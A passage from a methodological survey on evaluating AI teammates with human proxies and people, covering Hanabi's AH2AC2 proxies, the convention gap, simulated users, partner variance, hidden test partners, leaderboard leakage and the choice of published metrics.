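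Having everyone negotiate with both agents removes the differences in skill, but it creates an order effect. Say people learn from their first session, so that whichever agent they meet second gets 6 points less. If everyone meets A first, B's measured lead is only 4 points. The solution is to vary the order, ideally at random but with equal numbers in each order:

| Person | First agent | A's points | B's points | B's lead |
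|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | 70 | 74 | 4 |
| Ben | B | 54 | 70 | 16 |
| Cleo | A | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Dev | B | 24 | 40 | 16 |
| Average | | 47 | 57 | 10 |

The average lead is now exactly right with only four people. Real scores also vary by luck, so no actual study would give such an exact result.

Changing the order works this well only if both agents have the same effect on the session that follows. If A bluffs a lot, people who meet it first may distrust B, while people who meet B first have no such reason to distrust A. Longer breaks might help a little, but the cleanest remedy is to use only first sessions, which requires many more people.

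Comparing how the same person plays with different AI teammates is also harder in a quiz. A player who has heard a question can't answer it again with another teammate, so each teammate needs new questions, and some will be easier than others. The organisers would have to rotate the question sets as well as the order of the teammates.

It also isn't practical for every person to meet every agent. With HAN's 19 official entrants and the pilot's five-minute limit, one session with each agent could take 95 minutes, and people would be tired and well practised by the end. Organisers therefore have good reason to eliminate some agents automatically first, or to give each person only a few.

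Comparing even a few agents takes many negotiations. If scores with people vary about as much as in HAN's online tournaments, with a standard deviation of 42 on a scale of 100, and each person meets one agent, then each agent needs $8 \times 42^2/5^2 \approx 560$ negotiations for a 5-point difference between two agents to reach two standard errors. Five finalists would need about 2,800, almost twice as many as the whole pilot.

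## Do scores with human proxies predict scores with people?

Whether a human proxy can stand in for people depends on what it has to get right. There are at least three possibilities:

- The proxy resembles people on average. For example, it might give hints as often as they do, or choose the same move in most positions.
- Agents finish in the same order with the proxy as they would with people.
- An agent's score with the proxy predicts the score it would get with people.

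A proxy can do one of these without the others. Suppose four agents play a game with a proxy and then with people:

| Agent | Score with the proxy | Score with people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 16 |
| B | 19 | 17 |
| C | 14 | 12 |
| D | 10 | 6 |

The proxy's scores put the agents in almost the right order, with only A and B swapped, but they are 2 to 5 points too high. The error differs from agent to agent, so subtracting the same number from every score would not correct them. A proxy could also choose the same move as a person 95% of the time and still get the order wrong, because A and B might differ mainly in how they handle the other 5%.

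A contest mainly needs proxies that rank agents in the same order as their scores with people would, while a company deciding whether an agent is ready for customers needs to know the score itself. Dizdarević and colleagues checked how closely their Hanabi proxies resemble people, but a close resemblance doesn't guarantee that the proxies predict either the ranking or the scores.

### Comparing two rankings

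Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If $n$ agents appear in both rankings and agent $i$'s two places differ by $d_i$, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$\rho$ is 1 if the two rankings have the same order and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. In the example, A and B each move by one place, so $\rho = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$.

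A high rank correlation is weak evidence when there are only four agents, because they have just $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ possible orders. A proxy that ranked them at random would match the human order exactly about 4% of the time, and would reach a correlation of 0.8 or better in 4 cases out of 24, or 17%. With ten agents there are more than 3.6 million orders, and a random ranking would reach 0.56 or better only about 5% of the time.

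The correlation also depends on which agents are tested. D is so poor that almost any partner would expose it. Without D, the correlation in the example falls to 0.5, even though the proxy and the people haven't changed. Researchers can therefore make a proxy look better by including a few very weak agents, or worse by including agents that are equally good with people, since the ranking of those agents then depends on luck.

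The Overcooked studies each compared three to seven agents. The agents ranked in mostly the same order with clones as with people, except in kitchens where the clones played badly. With so few agents, this is only modest evidence.

### The convention gap

Average behaviour can look human even if a proxy misunderstands its partner's hints. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, developed a measure that comes closer to the conventions themselves, the one that Fukushima and Puphal later applied to the AH2AC2 games. It shows how much less often plays fail than the hints' literal content and the visible cards would suggest. Over $N$ plays,

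$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the literal chance that play $i$ fails, and $y_i$ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it didn't.

For example, suppose hints have shown that a card is red or blue and that it isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. The player can also see one copy each of the red 2, red 3, red 4 and blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. The remaining possibilities are:

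| Card | Copies the player can't see | Playable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3, red 4, red 5 | 1 each | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Five of the eight unseen copies would fail, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players in such positions failed only 10% of the time, their gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

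Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what happened in the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap means that the partner's choices revealed something more. That could be a shared convention, but a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap.

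They calculated it for three kinds of team:

| Who played the card | Plays | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person, with another person | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| A person, with an AI agent | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| An AI agent, with an AI agent | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

This does not show a difference between people and machines in general. The AI pairs were simple rule-based programs, and 82% of their plays were cards certain to succeed, for which the gap has to be zero. Off-Belief Learning agents reached +21.7 at level 5. The people in the first two rows also came from different groups: players on hanab.live and participants in an earlier experiment.

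That experiment randomly assigned one of three AI partners to each game. An agent called Outer gave informative hints without considering what the person would do next. Intentional chose hints to prompt a particular move by the person. Full did the same and also looked for moves that the person's hints might be intended to prompt.

| AI partner | Expected failures by the person | Actual failures | Gap, in points |
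|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |

Two participants supplied more than half of the human plays, but the difference also appears when each person counts equally. All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, by an average of 19.7 points.

So the same person can seem to read hints expertly with one partner and poorly with another. The AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from players with shared conventions, will be paired with some partners that are more like Outer. It is mildly encouraging that people took about the same literal risks with all three agents, even though the risks succeeded much less often with Outer. The median participant played only two games, so a proxy that doesn't learn from such failures may be a reasonable imitation of a person's first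 few games.

### What a clone loses

Fukushima and Puphal used the gap to test whether behavioural cloning preserves human conventions. They trained a clone on 1,700 of AH2AC2's published two-player games. As a control, they trained a second clone in the same way on games that a level 5 Off-Belief Learning agent played with itself. They registered their predictions before training either clone.

When each clone played with copies of itself, the human clone scored zero in every game and the control clone scored zero in 97% of games. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each clone with the level 5 agent for 500 games and analysed only the clone's plays.

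The human clone had kept the commonest convention, which is to play a card immediately after a colour hint points it out. When that card was the newest in the hand, the clone's gap was +59.9 points, compared with +56.8 for the level 5 agent itself. The rarer conventions had disappeared:

| Card played | People on hanab.live | People in the AH2AC2 games | Human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint to a different card | +61.3 | +48.9 | −5.7 |
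| Right after a rank hint to a different card | +41.1 | +39.9 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, no hint has touched it | +48.8 | +37.2 | −32.0 |
| Older card, no hint has touched it | +43.2 | +35.3 | −17.6 |

The AH2AC2 column is the fairer comparison because the clone learned from those games. When the clone played its newest card and no hint had pointed to that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. The clone had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but it had not learned when they make them.

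The control clone's gaps in different situations correlated at 0.93 with those of the agent it copied, so the training method wasn't simply broken. Fukushima and Puphal think the human clone lost these conventions because they are rare. For instance, plays of untouched newest cards make up only 1.1% of plays in the AH2AC2 games.

One weakness of this comparison is that the figures for people come from games between two people, while the clone's partner was a program that hardly ever uses such hints. A real person who expected a finesse from that program would also play the wrong card. Fukushima and colleagues' data show a similar effect. When people played untouched cards with another person, they failed 22% of the time, compared with an expected 69%. With AI partners they failed 84% of the time, compared with a literal chance of 72%. Some of the clone's failures may therefore be due to its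 partner, and finding out how many would require games between people and the level 5 agent.

The control clone gives cleaner evidence because its partner was the agent it had learned from, and so used the right conventions. On untouched newest cards, that agent had a gap of +23.5 points when paired with itself, but the control clone's gap was only +2.6. With this little data, cloning does seem to lose rare habits.

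Fukushima and Puphal point out that they did not test the proxies AH2AC2 actually uses, which had far more data and further training by reinforcement learning. At the rates they report, 1,700 games contain roughly 450 plays that follow a colour hint to a different card. The full two-player collection would contain about 26,000 if such plays are equally common there. More data also helped the control, whose correlation with the original agent in self-play rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000. The real proxies may well have kept the finesse. The organisers could check by calculating the gap for games between their own proxies.

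### Hanabi rankings with programs and with people

A direct test of rankings requires the same agents to play with both human proxies and people. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, but they used a pool of other programs instead of human proxies. Each pairing of programs played 125 two-player games. The researchers then chose eight agents to play with 241 people. Each person played one practice game and three more games with each of two agents.

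These are the average scores for six of the eight agents when they played with other programs:

| Agent | Partners trained by the same method | Partners of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 22.0 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| SmartBot | – | 10.4 |

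Other-Play and Any-Play, which trains an agent to cope with varied partners, scored highest when paired with other kinds of programs (cross-play). With people, both scored lower than the Off-Belief Learning agents. Across all the agents, cross-play scores and scores with people were still positively correlated, but only weakly.

An earlier experiment by the same group found a similar problem with SmartBot, the strong hand-written program. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people played three games each with SmartBot and Other-Play, and scores with the two did not differ significantly. A sample this small could miss a real difference, but there was no sign of the six-point lead that Other-Play has in the table.

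Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of cross-play score depends on which programs are in the pool. Several programs in their pool came from the same line of research as Other-Play, which may have raised its score.

Scores with human proxies may predict scores with people better than scores with the mixed pool of programs do. The two-player AH2AC2 leaderboard of 2025 ranked Off-Belief Learning above Other-Play, and Other-Play above self-play. The available results with people are in the same order. Off-Belief Learning beat Other-Play in the 2025 experiment with 241 people, and Other-Play beat a self-play agent in the 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues. With the mixed pool, Other-Play scored higher than Off-Belief Learning.

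This is probably the best evidence that AH2AC2's rankings predict how agents do with people. Neither experiment recruited its players from the H-Group, so the order doesn't seem to depend on knowing that group's conventions. But a random ranking of three agents would match this order one time in six, and agents with the same name in different studies were trained separately and differ in detail. The three are also fairly far apart on the leaderboard. It seems reasonable to trust the proxies to rank agents whose scores differ by several points, but not a close pair such as Off-Belief Learning and BR-BC, especially as BR-BC practised with a clone of players from the same community.

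### The Lunar Lander study

In October 2026, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* set out a direct test of whether cross-play rankings hold with people. In its two-player version of the video game Lunar Lander, the agent always controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land the craft alone.

Some of the agents practised with partners that had human-like limits. These constrained partners see the game with a delay, need time to press a key and recover before the next press, and don't notice small changes in speed or tilt. Each has slightly different limits.

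To find out whether these partners play like people, the researchers compared them with 20 volunteers, who each landed the craft alone ten times. They took 22 measurements of each player's style, such as how long the player held each key. They then calculated the energy distance between the groups:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y) = 2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y| - \mathbb{E}|X-X'| - \mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are random players from one group, $Y$ and $Y'$ are random players from the other, and $|X-Y|$ is the distance between two players' measurements. Subtracting the distances within each group keeps the groups from seeming far apart just because the members of one differ a lot from each other.

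The distance between the volunteers and the constrained partners was 4.12, compared with 7.41 between the volunteers and ordinary trained agents. As a baseline, the researchers repeatedly split the volunteers into random halves. The halves were about 1.19 apart, and 95% of the splits gave distances between 0.57 and 3.03. The constrained partners are therefore closer to people than ordinary agents are, but still recognisably different. AH2AC2's checks would be easier to interpret with a similar comparison between two groups of people.

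Even here, some behaviors are exceptions to the pattern in overall distance. People left both controls alone 45% of the time, and ordinary agents did so almost exactly as often, but the constrained partners did so only 31% of the time.

The researchers compared four ways of training the agent, and tested each with four kinds of unfamiliar partner. The averages for constrained partners are partly calculated from the reported differences:

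| How the agent trained | Average with all four kinds of partner | With constrained partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based training | 251.7 | 192.9 |
| With constrained partners | 250.8 | 203.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 244.4 | 182.6 |
| With a partner that was also learning | 227.7 | 173.5 |

In the planned study with people, each of the 100 participants will land the craft 20 times alone, 20 times with each type of agent in random order, and 20 times alone again. This will take about 20 minutes. The study will use ten separately trained agents of each type, so that one lucky training run can't determine the result. As of October, the study was scheduled but had not started.

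Even when finished, the study may not settle much about rankings in general. With four types of agent, a random ranking would match perfectly 4% of the time, but the top three types score so closely in cross-play that their order is hardly a prediction. The only clear prediction is that the agents trained with a learning partner will come last, and a random ranking would get that right a quarter of the time.

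The paper's two aims also conflict. Its main claim is that training with constrained partners makes agents better with people. A clear win for those agents would support this claim, but it would also mean that cross-play missed an important difference. Comparing the cross-play and human scores of all 40 agents would be more informative, although the human scores would be noisy with ten participants per agent.

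### Predicting the score itself

The AH2AC2 leaderboard may rank Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play and self-play correctly, but its scores seem less reliable as predictions of scores with people. The self-play agent averaged 10.16 with the proxies under strict scoring. The self-play agent that Hu and colleagues tested with people would have averaged at most 3.75 under the same rule. The agents were different, and the people were board game club members rather than H-Group players, so the proxies may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who expected 10 points with ordinary players would have greatly overestimated the score.

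The treatment of the third mistake can change the conclusion as well. Fukushima and colleagues calculated average scores for their three kinds of team under both rules:

| Team | Strict scoring | Lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Two AI agents | 10.7 | 11.7 |
| A person and an AI agent | 7.2 | 12.1 |

The AI pairs scored 3.5 points higher than the mixed teams under strict scoring, but the two were about level under lenient scoring. A third mistake ended 57% of the mixed teams' games but only 26% of the AI pairs' games. A forecast made under one scoring rule therefore can't be assumed to hold under the other. The comparison doesn't show how any one agent's score changes when its partner is a person instead of a program, because the AI agents in the two rows were different programs.

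A larger convention gap also does not mean a higher score. People had the largest gap with Full but their highest strict average, 12.1, with Intentional.

### Simulated users

The same problem has come up with language-model agents that do tasks for a user, such as changing a flight or writing a program. Researchers often test these agents with a second language model standing in for the user.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, but replaces the simulated customers with people and keeps the agent, tasks and scoring the same. Apart from chance, any change in the score must then come from the customers. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, found that an agent's success rate can differ between simulated and real users, and concludes that simulated users are "unreliable proxies for human users".

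That is evidence against using simulated users to forecast success rates. Simulated users could still rank agents correctly if the error were similar for every agent.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had six user simulators replay 351 real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things such as web apps and games. The simulator that came closest to the reference ranking of the agents was not the one that behaved most like the real users. So the most human-like proxy may not give the most accurate ranking, at least for this kind of work.

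The researchers also tested whether the usual checks would catch a bad simulator. They introduced ten faults, such as making the simulated user pursue the wrong goal, stop too early or approve broken work. Sets of checks from three earlier projects each caught only five or six. None of the three detected when the simulated user favoured one agent, although this changed the agents' scores and ranks. The combined scores were even higher for simulated users that accepted broken work than for normal ones.

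Zhou and colleagues' checks caught all ten faults, but this is limited evidence that the checks work, because the team designed them in response to these failures. The favouritism result is still a useful warning for AH2AC2, because a proxy could pass general checks of its behaviour yet suit one kind of agent much better than another.

A simulated user sets the goal and judges the result, while Hanabi players share a goal that the rules fix in advance. A proxy in Hanabi can't declare a bad game a success, so it has fewer ways to distort the score than a simulated user does.

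### Scores and preferences

Even an accurate forecast of the score may not show which agent people would rather play with. In the 2021 experiment by Siu and colleagues, people scored about the same with SmartBot and Other-Play but clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it easier to understand and thought it was the better player. One participant scored a total of 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot, but still expressed the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

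Experienced players especially criticized Other-Play, perhaps because it ignored hints that any experienced partner would understand. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one participant complained. Some people eventually stopped trying to cooperate with it, which a proxy that never gets frustrated can't reproduce.

The 2025 experiment by Siu and colleagues allowed a broader comparison. After playing with an agent, people rated it on teamwork, trust and predictability, among other things. The table shows how well different scores correlated with these ratings. One of the eight agents made random moves, so the researchers calculated most of the correlations with and without it:

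| Score | With the random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Team score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Agent's self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with the same training method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with other kinds of program | 0.37 | 0.05 |

The random agent makes self-play and cross-play scores look far more useful for predicting the ratings than they are, just as D did in the example with four agents. Without it, scores from cross-play with other kinds of program were essentially no help in predicting the ratings.

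Siu and colleagues conclude that an agent's scores with other AI agents predict people's ratings better than its scores with people do. The evidence for this is thin. Without the random agent, the best AI-only score has a correlation of 0.23 with people's ratings, compared with 0.20 for scores with people, and the 0.23 covers only the trained agents.

The correlations are also low partly because people disagree with each other. Suppose ratings average 20 for one agent and 24 for another, with a standard deviation of 8 around each average. A measure that always identified the better-liked agent would have a correlation of only 0.24 with the individual ratings. A contest needs to rank agents rather than predict each person's opinion, so some of these scores may be more useful for that purpose than the table suggests. Cross-play with other kinds of program isn't one of them, because the two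 agents that did best on it, Other-Play and Any-Play, got low ratings.

Obvious mistakes seem to matter a lot. Participants could press a button when they thought the agent's last move was questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the information available to the agent was already enough to show that the card would fail. Organisers could count such mistakes in games with a proxy without modelling people's feelings.

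Better questionnaires would help too. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two, one about how cooperative a partner seemed and one about whether the pair felt like a team. In one of the paper's studies, 94 students each played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. They were told which partners were human after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires, which may have influenced their answers. The paper reports that both questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones. A similar study with a human proxy as a fourth partner could compare the proxy with a real person on both scores and ratings, the comparison that AH2AC2's organisers left to future work.

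## How the designs differ and what each choice costs

The main cases differ on almost every point of design:

| Case | Partners | Size of pool | Who can inspect them | Attempts | Games per entry | Score | People as partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCup drop-in games, physical robots, 2015 | Other entrants' robots | 26 | Entrants, partly, through published strategies | One a year | A share of 19 games | Match results and judges' marks | No |
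| Overcooked study, 2019 | Clones of human players | One test clone per kitchen | Anyone, since publication | Unlimited | Up to the researcher | Points for soup | In a separate test |
| Melting Pot contest, 2023 | Trained bots | 51 hidden scenarios | Organisers | Two a day, then up to three in the final | Up to 4,080 in the final | Group's average return, rescaled | No |
| AH2AC2, 2025 | Human proxies | Two for each number of players | Organisers | One run | 1,000 with two players, 1,000 with three | Mean and median | No |
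| HAN, 2026 | Simulated people, then people | Not announced | Organisers | Unlimited until the deadline | Not announced | Advantage and questionnaires | For selected agents |
| QANTA, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini, and people at live events | One model, plus the human players | Anyone can use the model | A final system by the deadline | A set of quiz questions | Points, and effect on the teammate's accuracy | Yes |

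### Two partners or a thousand

A standard error that counts only games covers luck with the cards. But a different choice of partners would also change an agent's score. Suppose an evaluator draws $P$ partners at random from a large population, and the agent plays $G$ games with each. Write $\sigma_P$ for the standard deviation of the agent's true average from one partner to the next, and $\sigma_G$ for the standard deviation of its scores with a single partner. The variance of its mean score is then

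$$\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_G^2}{P \times G}$$

In an invented example roughly the size of AH2AC2's two-player test, an agent plays 500 games with each of 2 partners. The standard deviation is $\sigma_P = 1.5$ between partners and $\sigma_G = 6$ between games with the same partner. Differences between partners add $2.25/2 = 1.125$ to the variance of the average score, and luck in the games adds $36/1000 = 0.036$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{1.161} \approx 1.08$. An evaluator who ignored the differences between partners would get $\sqrt{0.036} \approx 0.19$.

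More games with the same two partners hardly help. Even a million would leave a standard error of 1.06. Spreading the original 1,000 games over more partners helps a lot:

| Partners | Games with each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1.08 |
| 12 | 83 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.20 |

Twelve is a realistic number of test partners if the partners are programs. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested their agents with 12 held-out partners that had different preferences about how to do the task.

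The smaller figure, 0.19, is the right one if the claim is only about a fixed pool of partners. If a team replayed its 1,000 games with the same two proxies and new decks, its score would typically change by about that much. The smaller figure also suits a warehouse that owns two robots and wants a third to work with them. But anyone who uses the score to predict how the agent would do with other Hanabi players is treating the two proxies as a sample, and needs the larger figure.

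Comparing two agents with the same partners removes some of this error, because a weak partner that lowers every agent's score by 3 points doesn't change the gap between them. The remaining error depends on how much the gap varies from partner to partner. Off-Belief Learning leads BR-BC by 1.63 points with AH2AC2's two-player proxies. If that lead varied between partners with a standard deviation of 1.5, its standard error would be at least $1.5/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.06$, and the lead would not be convincing evidence about partners other than those two proxies.

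Two partners are too few to estimate well how much an agent's results vary from partner to partner. A 95% confidence interval from two partners extends 12.7 standard errors in each direction, instead of the usual 2 or so. The 2025 AH2AC2 leaderboard also averages the results of its two proxies, so readers can't see the difference between them.

The formula assumes that the partners are independent, and the proxies are not, because they learned from the same games. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, propose a simple measure of a pool's diversity:

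$$D = 1 - \frac{\text{average cross-play score within the pool}}{25}$$

$D$ is 0 if all the partners get perfect scores with each other and 1 if they always score 0. Nekoei and colleagues also require each partner to play well with somebody, since a pool of agents that make random moves would also have a high $D$. Dizdarević and colleagues found that their proxies scored about as well with each other as with themselves. The two-player proxies score just under 23 points with each other, so $D$ is roughly 0.09, and the second proxy adds little variety to the test.

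Fukushima and Puphal calculated their margins of error by pair of players rather than by game because the 425 human games they took from hanab.live came from only 95 pairs.

The Lunar Lander study planned in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* will give each of its 100 participants a personal baseline in the statistical model. This accounts for some people being better pilots than others, but not for some people working better with a particular agent. If the researchers enter every landing separately, the model will count one person's repeated good landings with an agent that suits them as independent evidence. The researchers could avoid this by first averaging each person's landings with each agent, or by having the model account for differences in how people respond to the agents.

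### What secrecy costs

When test partners are open, anyone can check whether they behave sensibly and can repeat a published result years later without asking permission. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for research on ad hoc teamwork, includes hand-written test teammates for Hanabi, Overcooked and a food-gathering game, and describes how each one behaves. A Hanabi teammate called Cautious, for example, avoids plays that could lose the team a life. The developers also provide data they recorded from people playing the food-gathering game with bots.

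Anyone can also train with open partners. A researcher who reports a high score with one may have tried a hundred versions of an agent first, and readers have to trust that this didn't happen.

AH2AC2's hidden proxies largely prevent this, but make outside scrutiny much harder. When Fukushima and Puphal wrote new code to measure conventions, they had the games from an earlier study, so they could first test the code on 9,017 plays. It gave exactly the same probabilities as the earlier study. Nobody outside the AH2AC2 team can run a similar check on the proxies' games with each other. An outsider could record the proxies' moves during an official evaluation, but that would use up a team's only run, and the results would partly reflect the agent the proxies were playing with.

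A hidden partner also depends on the organisers who host it. If they stop running the server, nobody can add a score to the leaderboard or verify an old one. If they fix a fault in a proxy, scores from before and after the fix are not comparable. The organisers can also practise with the proxies without limit, so other people have to trust that they didn't use this advantage for their own entries.

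In the negotiation league HAN, ANAC compromises by keeping the code of entrants' agents private until it has announced the winners and then publishing all of it. Anyone can negotiate with the previous season's agents online. Organisers could likewise hide test partners for a season, release them afterwards and build new ones for the next. Dizdarević and colleagues could train new proxies on their more than 140,000 private games, though the new proxies would probably have much in common with the old ones.

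### How published scores leak a hidden test

Hiding a test doesn't fully protect it if people can submit repeatedly and see their scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on an ordinary machine-learning contest, in which entrants have to guess thousands of hidden yes-or-no labels:

1. Submit many sets of random answers and note the scores.
2. Throw away every set that got less than half the answers right.
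3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sets gave.

Each remaining set did slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. With 4,000 questions, 400 random submissions would raise the final score to about 57%. The same method would score 50% on new questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the subject. After $k$ submissions on $n$ questions, the false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$.

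To stop entrants from exploiting the scores of repeated submissions, contests usually limit how often people can submit and round the scores. Blum and Hardt propose publishing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin; otherwise the leaderboard keeps showing the old score. With random submissions, each record makes the next one harder to reach, so the number of records grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, $k$, and the attacker learns very little.

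Most entrants are not trying to attack the test, though, and the evidence from real contests is fairly reassuring. When Blum and Hardt applied their rule to 1,785 submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, the ranking barely changed. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built fresh versions of well-known tests. Accuracy fell on the new versions, but improvements on the old ones largely carried over. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little severe overfitting.

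Kaggle shows scores on one part of the test during a contest and uses another part for the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) reports that the team leading the public ranking in a competition to detect the Higgs boson fell to eighth in the final one. The team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, have acknowledged a similar risk of entries being tuned to the test. By 2024 they had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

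Detailed feedback makes the problem worse. Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks that each combine five to ten criteria, using thousands of submissions. When the attacker saw only new records in the overall score, it came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when it also saw the scores on each task for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on every task. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development, but their result is a reason to be careful with separate scores for each partner. Those scores would otherwise be very useful, and organisers could publish them after a season has closed.

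Entrants may learn more about the test partners from watching them play than from scores. AH2AC2's entrants see every move the proxies make, but they get only one attempt. Melting Pot revealed less per attempt because entrants uploaded their agents and mostly saw only scores, but its ten-day practice phase allowed 20 submissions per team, or up to 460 from the 23 teams.

A single run prevents a team from responding to its own score, but later teams can still learn from other teams' scores, so a fixed pool gradually becomes a weaker test as the leaderboard grows. Submission limits slow this down if people can't open extra accounts. The GLEE Competition (2026) lists each account on its leaderboard only once, by its best agent. This keeps one account from filling the top places but still rewards people for entering several agents in case one scores well by luck.

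Testing agents with new partners is the best way to stop teams from tailoring them to the test. Melting Pot's final included 39 scenarios on which nobody had seen a score, but the organisers also counted 12 from the practice phase. If they had ranked the teams on the 39 alone, no team could have used earlier feedback to tailor its agent to the final scenarios. But if the partners change every year, nobody can compare scores across years, as happened at RoboCup. Organisers can partly solve this by running a few old agents with the new partners. If the old agents all score 2 points lower than before, the new partners are probably about 2 points harder.

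### Which number to publish

Suppose four agents each play many games with the same five people, who also rate them out of 10. The table gives each agent's average score with each person:

| Agent | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev | Eva | Mean | Median | Worst partner | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 23 | 17 | 16 | 10 | **18** | 17 | 10 | 6.0 |
| B | 22 | 21 | 20 | 12 | 5 | 16 | **20** | 5 | 5.2 |
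| C | 16 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 | **14** | 6.4 |
| D | 18 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 14 | 16 | 7 | **8.1** |

Each agent ranks first on one measure. A has the highest mean score, so it is the right choice if the aim is to earn as many points as possible over many games with people like these. But in that mean, A's excellent games with Ana and Ben offset its poor games with Eva, who doesn't benefit from how well A plays with the others.

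B has the higher median, which shows how an agent does with a typical partner. B's median would be the same even if B scored 0 with both Dev and Eva. In AH2AC2, where the median is taken over games, BR-BC and Fictitious Co-Play have almost the same three-player mean (11.89 and 11.55), but medians of 12 and 6. The organisers were right to publish both the mean and the median, since each alone gives a very different impression of how the two agents compare.

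Agent C is unremarkable but dependable. Its worst result is the best of the four, so it might suit a hospital or any other place where people can't choose their partners. However, the worst-partner score depends on how many partners are tested. Suppose an agent is equally good with everyone, with a true average of 15, and each measured average has a standard error of 1. The lowest of 5 measured averages will be about 13.8, and the lowest of 50 will be about 12.8. An agent tested with more partners will therefore look worse even if it is just as good. Measuring the worst-partner score reliably also takes many games with each partner, whereas the mean benefits more from additional partners.

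Although D has the lowest mean, people prefer it, perhaps because it makes fewer baffling moves. A human proxy can't fill in a questionnaire like those of Attig and colleagues, which is a good reason to involve some people even in a contest that relies mainly on proxies.

Combining the measures can easily give one of them more weight than the organisers intended, as RoboCup's experience with judges' marks shows. HAN avoided this by naming separate winners for negotiating results and for people's impressions. Organisers who want a single winner should at least choose the measure before they see the results, because in a case like this one they could otherwise give the prize to any of the four.

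### Partners that never change

Nekoei and colleagues argue that testing agents only on their first meeting with a partner is too narrow. In Hanabi, good players can follow conventions that contradict each other, so no single strategy will work with every expert from the start. An agent that starts badly with a new partner but soon learns that partner's habits may therefore be more useful than one that starts reasonably well and never improves.

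They call this ability few-shot coordination and measure it with adaptation regret. If $C_j^*$ is the best score available with partner $j$, and agent $i$ scores $C_{ij}^t$ in game $t$, the regret after $T$ games is

$$R_T(i,j) = T\,C_j^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{ij}^t\right]$$

which is the number of points the agent has missed so far. Say the best possible score with some partner is 22. One agent scores 15 in every game. Another scores 10 in the first game, improves by 2 points a game and levels off at 20. After three games, their regrets are 21 and 30, so the steady agent is ahead. After six they are level at 42, and after ten the learner is ahead by 50 to 70. The number of games in a test can therefore decide who wins it.

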